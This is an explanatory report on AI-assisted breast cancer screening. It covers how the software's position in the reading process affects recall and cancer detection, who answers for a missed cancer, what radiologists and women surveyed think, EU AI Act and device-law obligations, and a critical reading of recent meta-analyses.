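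Both habits lead to fewer recalls, and a programme could have them at once. Its readers might overlook cancers that the software hasn't marked, while its meetings dismiss some that it has. Tests of the software alone would reveal neither problem. According to AuntMinnie's summary of their editorial on the Nottingham experiment, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Harvard Medical School similarly argue that evaluation has to move from the algorithm to the complete diagnostic system.

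A meeting could also treat the absence of a mark from the software as evidence that a woman doesn't have cancer. If the Stockholm meetings had recalled none of the women whom only radiologists had flagged, they would have avoided 605 false alarms and missed 18 cancers. That looks like a good trade by the standard of 20 false alarms per cancer, but radiologists could then never recall a woman unless the software had also flagged her. The Nottingham results show how many cancers radiologists can miss when they rely on the absence of a mark.

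For women with a high score and no visible sign of cancer, another test may be better than a decision based on the mammogram. A study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* suggests that a score threshold could help readers decide whom to recall for supplemental screening. The meeting would then not have to choose between the software's flag and what the radiologists see. The threshold would have to be high, because if Stockholm had offered a further test to all 1,800 women whom only the software flagged and the meetings dismissed, it would have more than doubled the number of women called back.

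## Who is responsible for the decision

When a Stockholm meeting dismisses the software's flag, identifiable radiologists have made a decision and can later be asked to explain it. Under the other arrangements it is harder to say who decided, partly because "responsible" can mean several things. Clinical sign-off means that a named person enters the judgement in the woman's record and stands by it. Legal liability determines who must answer a claim and pay compensation. The programme has its own duty because it buys the software and chooses the score that triggers action, and it should check the results afterwards.

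These responsibilities often fall on different people. Each reader in the English programme signs for their own report, but if a woman sues, the NHS body that employs the reader normally answers the claim. In Sweden, care providers must carry patient insurance that pays for avoidable injuries without proof of negligence. A radiologist may therefore sign off a reading made under a cut-off that the programme chose, while an insurer would pay if the reading proved wrong.

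### The last decision in each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who decides last | Error that someone could blame on her | What the programme chose beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and marks during the read | The two readers, then the consensus meeting if there is a flag | Following a wrong score, or overlooking a cancer without a mark | What the screen shows, and when |
| Triage, low score | The single reader | Calling a cancer normal when no colleague will look | The score below which one reader is enough |
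| Safety net | The reader who accepts or rejects the warning | Rejecting a correct warning | The score that triggers a warning |
| Replacement reader | The one radiologist, or the meeting if she or the software flags | Missing a cancer that the software also misses, or dismissing its flag | The software's cut-off |
| Extra reader | The radiologists who review the software's flags | Dismissing a correct flag | The cut-off and the number of reviewers |
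| No reading | Nobody on the day | None | The score below which nobody looks |

In Germany, a radiologist's decision to reject an AI warning is final only if the other radiologist has also called the examination normal. The Swedish trial MASAI instructed radiologists to recall women with the highest AI scores, so a radiologist who did not recall such a woman had departed from the programme's default and would have to explain why.

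Software also leaves a record. If two radiologists overlook a faint sign when double reading without AI, the file contains two normal results. If a radiologist dismisses a software warning about the sign, the file may also show that the software marked the right spot and that she disagreed. The radiologists' judgement may have been just as reasonable in both cases, but the second looks much worse in hindsight.

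### What Swedish breast radiologists think

In the autumn of 2021, a few months after MASAI and the Stockholm trial began, a Lund University group asked Swedish breast radiologists who should be responsible for AI. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023) reports the main results. The group sent 45 questions to the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging, to which most of the country's breast radiologists belong, and 47 of its 105 members answered (44.8%). Two-thirds of the respondents were over 50, and more than three-quarters read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Nearly half had never used AI in their work. Lång also leads MASAI, and some respondents may have been reading for that trial.

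Respondents rated each party's responsibility for an assessment separately, so the shares do not add up to 100%. Of the 47 respondents, 31 held the radiologist responsible to a high or somewhat high degree when AI is an addition to the radiologists, but only six did when AI reads alone. In that case, more respondents held the care provider and the developer responsible. The number who held the AI system itself responsible also rose, from 18 to 23, although a program cannot pay compensation or explain an assessment to a patient. One respondent called the question "the most difficult part" and thought that healthcare should probably take responsibility, but that the system and its developer ought to.

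The most popular way to use AI, preferred by 21 respondents, was to have it replace one of the two readers. Another 14 preferred to add it to both readers, six chose triage, four did not want it at all, and two wanted it to read alone. Högberg and colleagues asked about accountability only for AI as an addition and AI as a stand-alone reader. Replacing one reader falls between those two, so the survey cannot show whether these radiologists would accept full responsibility for an examination that no colleague had read.

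One respondent worried about radiologists dismissing an AI finding that later proves to be cancer, and expected them to face this risk "all the time" because the software marks so much. Radiologists at the later Stockholm meetings did dismiss nearly all the flags that only the software had raised.

Respondents also feared losing their sense of what a normal breast looks like if software took over the normal examinations, and a reader needs that knowledge to overrule the software. Some valued reading as a rest from assessment clinics, where they perform ultrasound and biopsies on worried women all day. Twenty respondents expected AI to leave the breast radiologist's role unchanged, 15 expected it to strengthen the role and 12 expected it to weaken it.

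A second paper from the same survey, *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024), reports that 25 of the 47 radiologists would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, and 18 were uncertain. The researchers then asked which kinds of information would help respondents decide how far to trust an assessment.

| Information | Share who said it would help to a high or somewhat high degree |
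|---|---|
| How the system goes on learning after its introduction | 83% |
| Which data the developers trained it on | 77% |
| What in the image caused the score | 74% |
| How the developers labelled the training images | 74% |
| Which professions took part in the development | 68% |
| What would have to differ in the image to change the score | 60% |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 36% |

Only one of the three most popular items would help a radiologist assess an individual woman's mammogram. The other two describe the system as a whole, and a radiologist can do little with them while reading mammograms. Among respondents who had already used AI in screening, just over half said they had received little of the information they needed to review its accuracy, or were unsure whether they had.

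Respondents disagreed about whether they should have to look into these matters. One thought that radiologists need not do so once the authorities have approved a system. Another pointed out that few radiologists understand the physics behind a magnetic resonance image either. Others wanted much more insight before they relied on the software. Högberg and colleagues conclude that nobody has made clear what kind of checking medical professionals should do. With 47 respondents, most of them senior and none yet aware of the trial results, the percentages are a rough guide to opinion in 2021, and attitudes may have changed since.

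### What women and other radiologists expect

*Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 of 63 invited women who were screened at S:t Göran hospital during the Stockholm trial. When asked who would be responsible if the AI missed a cancer, many said the radiologist had the final responsibility. One said the responsible physician was always accountable, because "We can't blame the technology." But one woman thought that even a radiologist's mistake might come from faulty equipment, and another stressed that radiologists should not disregard the software when it signals a possible cancer.

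The interviewees forgave people more readily than machines. They saw a radiologist's mistake as human, but most expected medical technology to make none. Two gave the better reason that an AI program repeats its mistake in every woman with the same kind of image, while a tired radiologist misses a few cancers in a day. That argument supports holding the screening programme to a stricter standard than the radiologist, since only the programme can detect a repeated mistake.

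All 16 women in the study accepted AI as long as one radiologist still took part in the first assessment. Most of the women approached had declined to join, and those who agreed trusted the health service a great deal, so the sample probably underrepresents sceptics.

Participants in a Serbian study hardly raised responsibility without prompting. For *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues (2026) held two discussion groups with 16 radiologists and trainees and two with 17 women of screening age in the summer of 2024. A couple of the radiologists said that AI could not replace them because someone would have to account for its errors. One specialist said, "I wouldn't sign the AI results." She would happily run the software to see whether it agreed with her, but her own opinion would decide. Most of the women would trust only a doctor's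 reading. The few who accepted a combination of doctor and AI wanted the doctor to make the final decision, and one also wanted to know the radiologist's background.

The national programme requires two independent readings, but one radiologist in the Serbian groups said that in her small town, which is short of radiologists, one person reads each examination, usually at night and often on Sundays. For women there, the realistic alternative to one radiologist with AI is one overworked radiologist without it.

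Jovanović and colleagues also summarise surveys from elsewhere. Most radiologists in an Australian survey would not feel comfortable taking responsibility for AI triage. Half the doctors and medical students in an Omani survey thought that the manufacturer and the physician should share legal responsibility, and more than a third thought that the physician should bear it. Members of the European Society of Radiology who answered a 2019 survey were evenly divided over whether the radiologist alone should be responsible or the responsibility should be shared. None of these surveys measured how responsibility affects the way people read.

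### The rules on who must read

Germany's directive on early cancer detection requires two physicians to read every screening mammogram independently, so the PRAIM study could add tags and warnings without a change in the law, but its scenario of leaving 57% of examinations unread would require one. The English programme also requires two human readers, and the EDITH trial is testing arrangements that depart from this. Denmark gives its regions more discretion, and Copenhagen already uses single reading for low-risk examinations.

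Screening guidance is less binding than law, but it influences what a court or an expert witness regards as good practice. The European Commission's guidelines advise against a single reader with AI, while the Italian and Danish advice allows for one. A radiologist in Italy or Denmark who reads alone with AI would therefore be acting within national advice but against European advice, even though she did not choose to read alone. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare has begun work on guidelines for AI in healthcare, according to Viberg Johansson and colleagues.

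### The AI Act and its new date

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI products that need an independent body's approval as medical devices, such as software that helps to diagnose cancer. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and monitor how the system works.

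Neither article requires a physician to look at every image. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for a certain kind of biometric identification. How much oversight is enough depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a programme that leaves some examinations unread by radiologists might argue that it oversees the software through audits and sample checks. EU data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, to refuse decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. It is debatable whether this covers a letter reporting a normal result when no radiologist has read the mammogram.

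Most of these duties do not apply to mammography software yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, amended the Act because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Even then, systems already on the market will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline, which the original Act set at August 2030. A hospital that installs a product in 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore use it for some time without these duties applying.

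The amendment also allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products whose own legislation gives equivalent protection, and requires it to specify the cases by 2 August 2027. The Commission could therefore limit Article 14, on designing for human oversight, but not Article 26, which obliges the hospital to provide trained and supported people. The hospital's duty towards its readers should therefore survive whatever the Commission decides about the manufacturer's duties.

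The amendment also weakened the duty to teach staff about AI. Under the original Act, developers and users had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" as far as they could. They are now to take measures that support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. If a radiologist misjudges the software because nobody trained her properly, the hospital will find it easier to defend itself than under the old wording.

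### Device law and compensation

Until 2028 the main EU safeguard is the Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers must declare what the software is for, show that it works for that purpose, follow its performance once hospitals use it, and report serious incidents. The approval covers only the declared purpose, so a programme that used a reading aid as the sole reader would take on a risk that the manufacturer had not accepted. A single missed cancer may not count as an incident, because software with a sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss one cancer in ten. A rise in missed cancers would be different, but someone would have to count them to detect it.

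Lawmakers may loosen these rules too. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The proposal would also lower the risk class of some software and extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026).

Compensation is covered by separate laws. A claim against a doctor or hospital for careless reading depends on national law, where the usual test is whether a competent colleague would have acted in the same way. A claim against the manufacturer depends on whether the product was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. Under the directive, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer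 was careless, but must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court may presume part of this when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

A woman whose cancer was missed would find it hard to prove that the software was defective. She would have to show that it performed worse than people could reasonably expect, and one wrong score is weak evidence of that. She would also have to show that earlier treatment would have made a difference. A claim against the radiologist who signed the report is easier to make, because an expert can point to the missed spot on the old mammogram.

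### Can a radiologist answer for software she cannot check?

Those who find this unfair point to the reader's working conditions. Norwegian readers take a median of 25 seconds per examination. In that time a radiologist can judge the image, but she cannot know whether the software has become worse since its last update or performs badly on a new mammography machine. Many of the Swedish respondents who had used AI lacked the information to review its accuracy, and even with complete information, a single reader would not see enough cases to judge it.

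In the Danish figures, single readers found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-risk examinations, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 of these a year can expect to find one or two cancers that the software rated as low risk. If a software update doubled the number of such cancers, she would expect between two and three, but in an ordinary year chance alone would bring her three or more about one time in seven. Across the whole programme, the count would rise from 14 to 28, which would be good reason to investigate. Only the programme can check the software in this way, and only if it collects the results of all its readers and records which version produced each score.

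The reply is that the radiologist answers for her reading of the images, not for the software. She has the images in front of her and may recall any woman whatever the AI score, as the Danish readers did when they found those 14 cancers. Radiologists have long answered in the same way for their interpretation of magnetic resonance images, whose production they could not check. Two-thirds of the Swedish respondents also thought they were competent to judge whether an AI assessment is correct. If the software's presence excused a missed cancer, readers would have less reason to look carefully, although no study in breast screening seems to have tested whether accountability makes them more careful.

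As a Swedish respondent pointed out, AI differs from magnetic resonance and other earlier technologies because it takes over part of the assessment, while they improved the image. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If most competent readers err when they see a misleading score, a reader who does so has not fallen below the standard of her colleagues, and the programme should have expected such errors when it chose to show her the score. The MASAI researchers even wanted to make use of this bias. A programme that relies on low scores to make readers less suspicious cannot reasonably blame a reader for being influenced in that way.

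Those who hold the radiologist responsible and those who hold the screening programme responsible can both be right, because they are talking about different decisions. The radiologist can answer for what she did with a spot that she examined or that someone pointed out to her. The programme has to answer for errors that its choice of software, cut-off and display made more likely. Responsibility is hard to assign when a radiologist overlooks a visible cancer after a reassuring score, because no one can tell afterwards how much her reading and the programme's choices each contributed.

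### One missed cancer

Suppose a 58-year-old woman's mammogram shows a faint asymmetry, 8 millimetres across, in her left breast. She receives a normal result and finds a lump 15 months later. A radiologist who knows where to look can now see that the asymmetry was slight but significant. If the mammogram had ordinary double reading, two radiologists missed it. Each is responsible for her own reading, but a negligence claim might well fail because careful readers often miss such signs.

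When radiologists read with AI marks on the screen, the software may not have marked a cancer they missed. Both readers had the image and the time to search it, but in the Nottingham experiment, readers missed many more of the cancers that the software had failed to flag when they used it than when they did not. An expert witness who reads the mammogram without the software is therefore a poor standard of comparison. A fairer test would show the mammogram, with the same absence of AI marks, to several radiologists who do not know the outcome, mixed in with many normal examinations.

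Under triage, the woman's examination scores 5, so only one radiologist reads it. That radiologist signs alone and is responsible for missing the sign, but not for the absence of a second reader who might have seen it. The programme chose to do without the second reader, presumably because it expected to find more cancers elsewhere. It can defend that choice with its overall results, but it owes the woman the explanation and should not leave it to the radiologist.

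With a safety net, the software may have rated the examination highly suspicious and shown the reader a box around the asymmetry, which she rejected. The argument that she is responsible for the decision is strongest here, because she only had to check one spot that the software had pointed out. But a wrong rejection is not necessarily careless, since most of the warnings that readers accepted in PRAIM led to no cancer diagnosis. She should be judged on whether she had a reason, such as an unchanged appearance on an earlier mammogram. A programme that asks for a few words with every rejection would protect both the woman and the reader. If it instead treated every wrong rejection as a fault, readers would soon learn to accept every warning, and the consensus meetings would have to review the extra cases.

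If the software replaces the second reader, the same cancer can be missed in two ways. In the first, the software doesn't flag it and the only radiologist misses it too, on a mammogram she read without any AI output. She can't claim that a score misled her, but she can point out that the programme removed her colleague. In the second, the software flags the cancer and the radiologists at the consensus meeting dismiss the flag. At least two radiologists then looked at the right spot and decided against a recall, so no single reader should be blamed. Their decision is easy to defend if they recorded what they saw. If the minutes show only that the software alone raised the flag, nobody can tell whether the radiologists dismissed it because of the image or because it came from the software. The same applies to radiologists who review flags from software used as an extra reader.

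In the last arrangement, the software gives the examination a score of 3 and nobody looks at it. The Córdoba strategy would have left the examinations of eleven women with cancer unread. No radiologist has made an error, so neither the argument about fairness to the radiologist nor the reply to it applies. The woman can ask who approved the cut-off, how many cancers that person expected it to miss, and whether anyone has checked that number since. A programme that wants to leave examinations unread should therefore name a physician who signs for the cut-off, much as a reader signs for a report, and give that physician the authority to change it or stop the software.

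## Comparing recall rates across the arrangements

A physician who signs off on a cut-off needs to know how many women the programme will then recall. In the large prospective studies, recall rose slightly in MASAI, barely changed in PRAIM and fell by 4% in ScreenTrustCAD. The studies used AI at different points in the work, which may explain the differences, but they also used different products and cut-offs, in programmes that started with different recall rates.

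### Thirteen studies in three groups

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations. For each study they divided the rate with AI by the rate under the usual reading, so a recall ratio of 0.89 means 11% fewer recalls. Their triage group includes arrangements in which nobody reads the low-risk examinations.

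| Position of AI | Studies | Ratio of cancers found | Ratio of recalls | I² for recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 87% |
| Replacement reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | over 99% |
| Concurrent aid | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | not given |
| All | 13 | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) | about 99% |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of average ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If an interval includes 1, the rate could have risen or fallen, and only the interval for recall under triage excludes 1. I² estimates the share of the variation between the studies' results that is not due to chance, and for overall recall it is 99%. The average ratio of 1.00 combines studies in which recall fell by a fifth with one in which it almost doubled, so it doesn't mean that AI leaves recall unchanged.

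Only two of the 13 studies, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, were prospective trials. Two compared a service before and after it introduced AI, and nine were simulations, which combine the software's scores with decisions radiologists made years earlier.

Recall fell by 8% to 22% in the four triage simulations but rose by 5% in MASAI. Two of the simulations could not have shown a rise in recalls or in cancers detected, because the software only dismissed low-scoring examinations and the original decisions stood for the rest. The other two also recalled the highest-scoring women automatically, which can add recalls and detect more cancers. Radiologists could not react to the software in any of the four. Recalls rose by 15% when the Córdoba team left low-scoring examinations unread and had radiologists read the rest with AI support.

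### A gain of 2% and a gain of 29%

The pooled detection ratio for triage is 1.02, although radiologists in MASAI found 29% more cancers with AI. The results differ partly because pooling gives more weight to studies with more cancers, since chance affects their results less. By the published counts, MASAI carries about 6% of the weight in the triage group, and a single German simulation, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, carries about 65%. The radiologists in that simulation's data found 29 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about five times the usual rate, and the simulation compared triage with individual readers, not with double reading.

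The meta-analysis also used MASAI's interim result, a 20% gain in detection. Using the final result would raise the pooled ratio only to about 1.04, but it would raise I² for detection from 0% to about 50%. The studies agreed so closely partly because MASAI, the only trial among them, was still small.

Sossavi and colleagues add that the triage studies chose their cut-offs to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity, so most of them aimed for a ratio near 1. The simulations mainly estimate how many cancers a programme still detects when radiologists read less. The larger gain in MASAI came from radiologists who could see the AI's scores and marks, an effect the simulations left out.

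### Choices that change the averages

Among the replacement studies, the change in recall ranged from a 7% fall to a 90% rise. The 90% rise comes from a simulation at a Munich reference centre, which had no consensus meeting and counted as a recall every examination that the radiologist or the software flagged. The rate was 25.4% with the software and 13.4% without it. Most programmes would dismiss many of these flags before inviting any woman back.

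Because the six results differ so much, the statistical model gives them almost equal weight, and one extreme study has a large influence. Without the Munich study, the average recall ratio drops from 1.12 to about 1.01. The choice of cut-off matters almost as much. In their 2023 study of southern Denmark, Elhakim and colleagues tried two cut-offs on the same examinations. Recall rose from 2.70% to 3.36% with the cut-off that matched the first reader's sensitivity, but was 2.71% with the one that matched the first reader's specificity. The meta-analysis included only the higher figure. Using the lower figure and leaving out the Munich study reduces the average to about 0.96. AI replaces one reader in all these calculations, but the average can show either more recalls or fewer, depending on which studies and cut-offs are included.

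The meta-analysis's pooled recall ratio of 0.97 for concurrent aids cannot be right, because it is lower than the ratio in either study it combines. The ratio was 0.99 in the American study, where one radiologist read tomosynthesis images, and 1.13 in the earlier before-and-after study from Córdoba, where two radiologists read every examination. The meta-analysis also wrongly describes the Córdoba study as American.

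The published recall ratio can be reproduced exactly by comparing the American study's 688 recalls with AI to its 826 without, ignoring that the groups contained 5,883 and 7,002 examinations. With the correct rates, the pooled recall ratio is about 1.06 (0.93 to 1.20) and the detection ratio about 1.44 (1.12 to 1.84). Two before-and-after studies are weak evidence for either ratio, but the claim that marks raise detection without a "recall penalty" is less well supported than the published ratio suggests.

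### A pooled result that its authors reject

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues were more cautious about averaging in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). They pooled the detection results of three prospective studies: MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which radiologists reading alone found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The pooled ratio was 1.13, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55. They report it for completeness and advise readers not to use it.

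Their main reason is that the three studies addressed different questions. The software sorted examinations in one, replaced a reader in another and supported a lone reader in the third, so even the comparison group differed. The interval is also too wide to guide a decision, extending to 17% fewer cancers found with AI even though all three studies found more. It is this wide because three results give little information about how much such studies vary, so the method multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 2.

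Ciurescu and colleagues pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, separately from these three. The pooled estimate was 1.22 (1.08 to 1.37), a larger gain with a narrower interval. The reviewers still distrust it as confounded, because radiologists chose whether to use AI or the programme changed in other ways at the same time.

The pooled recall ratio across six studies was 0.95 (0.81 to 1.12), with an I² of 91%. MASAI and the Copenhagen programme both used triage and Transpara, but recall rose in MASAI (ratio 1.08) and fell in Copenhagen (0.80). Much of the gap probably comes from Copenhagen's unusually high recall in the year before AI. Measured against the region's previous screening round, Copenhagen's ratio would be about 0.98.

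The reviewers conclude that recall depends on the cut-off and on how a programme settles disagreements, not on the algorithm. The pattern is consistent with this, but they had no comparison that tested it. Their first search missed six of 24 eligible studies, including PRAIM, and a second procedure recovered some of them. They describe the interval-cancer results as still awaited, but the MASAI results appeared on 31 January 2026 (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026), a month after the period their search covered.

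### What varies along with position

Several other things differ between the studies, and each can change recalls or flags while the position of AI stays the same.

| What varies | Example |
|---|---|
| Cut-off | In southern Denmark, two cut-offs gave recall rates of 3.36% and 2.71% on the same examinations. |
| Starting recall rate | American radiologists recall about 10% of women and Dutch radiologists 2.3%, so AI has far more false alarms to remove in the United States. |
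| Blinded or unblinded second reads | English second readers agreed with a first reader's flag more often when they could see it. |
| Arbitration rule | With the same software, recall fell from 4.3% to 3.7% at one London centre and went from 4.1% to 4.2% at the other. |
| Software version | A newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers in Norway, up from 87.1%. |
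| Mammography machine | In one British region the software flagged 48.3% of examinations at the manufacturer's cut-off and 13.0% after local adjustment. |
| Readers' experience | The Danish second readers were more experienced than the first readers, so it mattered which of them the software replaced. |

In the London study by Warren and colleagues, the centre whose recall rate fell arbitrated only disagreements, so cases that both readers flagged were recalled without arbitration. With the software as second reader, more of the first readers' flags went to arbitration, where some were probably dismissed. The other centre reviewed every flag, whether or not the readers agreed, and its recall rate hardly changed.

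The British region's flags rose about threefold again after a software upgrade to its mammography machines, according to Ciurescu and colleagues. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* therefore estimated a separate cut-off for each of three devices, using the Youden index, which picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Among 10,000 women with 60 cancers, one percentage point of sensitivity is 0.6 cancers and one point of specificity is 99 false alarms, so the index gives equal weight to one additional cancer detected and about 166 additional false alarms. Researchers who instead set the cut-off to match the radiologists' specificity will report far fewer flags from the same product.

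### Several arrangements on the same mammograms

Researchers can remove most of these differences by applying several arrangements to the same examinations with the same software. Three large studies have done this. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) used Insight MMG on 249,402 Danish examinations. *Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes* (Fisches and colleagues, 2024) used Vara on about 1.66 million German examinations. De Vries and colleagues compared 17 arrangements of one product among the same 10,889 women in Grampian. The table gives changes relative to ordinary double reading.

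| Data | Arrangement | Recalls | Cancers found | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | AI replaces the first reader | no clear change | +1% | −49% |
| Denmark | AI replaces the second reader | −2% | −2% | −49% |
| Denmark | AI decides the lowest and highest scores alone | set to be equal | +2% | −50% |
| Germany | AI replaces one reader | −2% | +3% | −49% |
| Germany | AI replaces both readers | −8% | +1% | none left |
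| Germany | AI decides the lowest and highest scores alone | −14% | +8% | −84% |
| Grampian | AI as an extra reader | +11% | +10% | +6% |
| Grampian | AI replaces the second reader when it agrees with the first | −6% | one fewer | −44% |
| Grampian | AI replaces the second reader only to confirm a normal result | −12% | no change | −37% |

The Grampian arrangements ranged from cutting recalls by more than 12% to raising them by 12%, so the AI's place in the reading process clearly matters. Part of this difference follows from the design, since an extra reader whose flags are added to the usual recalls can only increase them, while software that can only confirm a normal result can only reduce them. The cut-off made less difference to the extra reader, which would have raised recalls by 9.3% with a stricter cut-off instead of 11.3%.

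The Danish comparison of the two reader positions used the same cut-off for both, so the result depended only on which radiologist stayed. Replacing the more experienced second readers with the software would have led the programme to recall about 150 fewer women and find about 30 fewer cancers. The Danish triage result can't show how triage affects recall, because the researchers chose its cut-offs to keep the recall rate the same. They chose those cut-offs on the same data they used for the test, which tends to overstate the software's performance.

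The effect of AI varies between screening programmes even when the software and its role are the same. When Vara alone decided the mammograms it scored lowest and highest, cancer detection rose by 8% in German data, 5% in British data and 18% in Swedish data. Vara's manufacturer paid for the study and had trained the software on German mammograms.

All these arrangements were simulated except the extra reader in Grampian, which was live. The simulations show what happens when a programme combines the same opinions by different rules, but not whether a radiologist flags more readily when she reads alone, sees a score or knows that her list contains more cancers.

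### A trial that would isolate position

To measure both effects together, a trial would have to randomise the position of AI and keep all other conditions the same. Ciurescu and colleagues describe most of the necessary controls, although they want to compare regions. Their trial would use one frozen version of an AI system, a cut-off set centrally by a written rule, and the same procedure for disagreements at every site. They would randomise whole screening units. Randomising clinic days within each unit, as in the British EDITH trial, would work better for comparing positions because the same radiologists and machines would serve every group.

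The cut-off is hard to set because its effect differs between the two positions. When the software replaces a reader, the cut-off determines which examinations go to a consensus meeting, and under triage it determines which ones get a second radiologist. The trial could apply the same cut-off in both groups, so that the software would flag the same kind of examination and only the next step would differ. But a cut-off that suits triage might send too many examinations to consensus meetings. Testing each position at two cut-offs would require more women, but it would show how much of a difference in recall comes from the cut-off.

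The trial should also separate the effect of where AI is used in the reading process from the effect of showing readers its result. In EDITH, readers in the triage group know the software's result, while those in the replacement group don't. A difference in recall between these groups could therefore come from seeing the result or from the number of readers. Adding a triage group whose readers don't see the result would separate these effects.

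To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 2.5% to 2.8%, such a trial needs about 45,000 women in each group. Detecting a one-fifth fall in interval cancers from the rate under double reading in MASAI takes about 200,000 per group. EDITH's target of 660,000 women would give each of its three groups 220,000, but the effective numbers will be smaller because the women will be spread over several AI products and those screened on the same day share the same readers.
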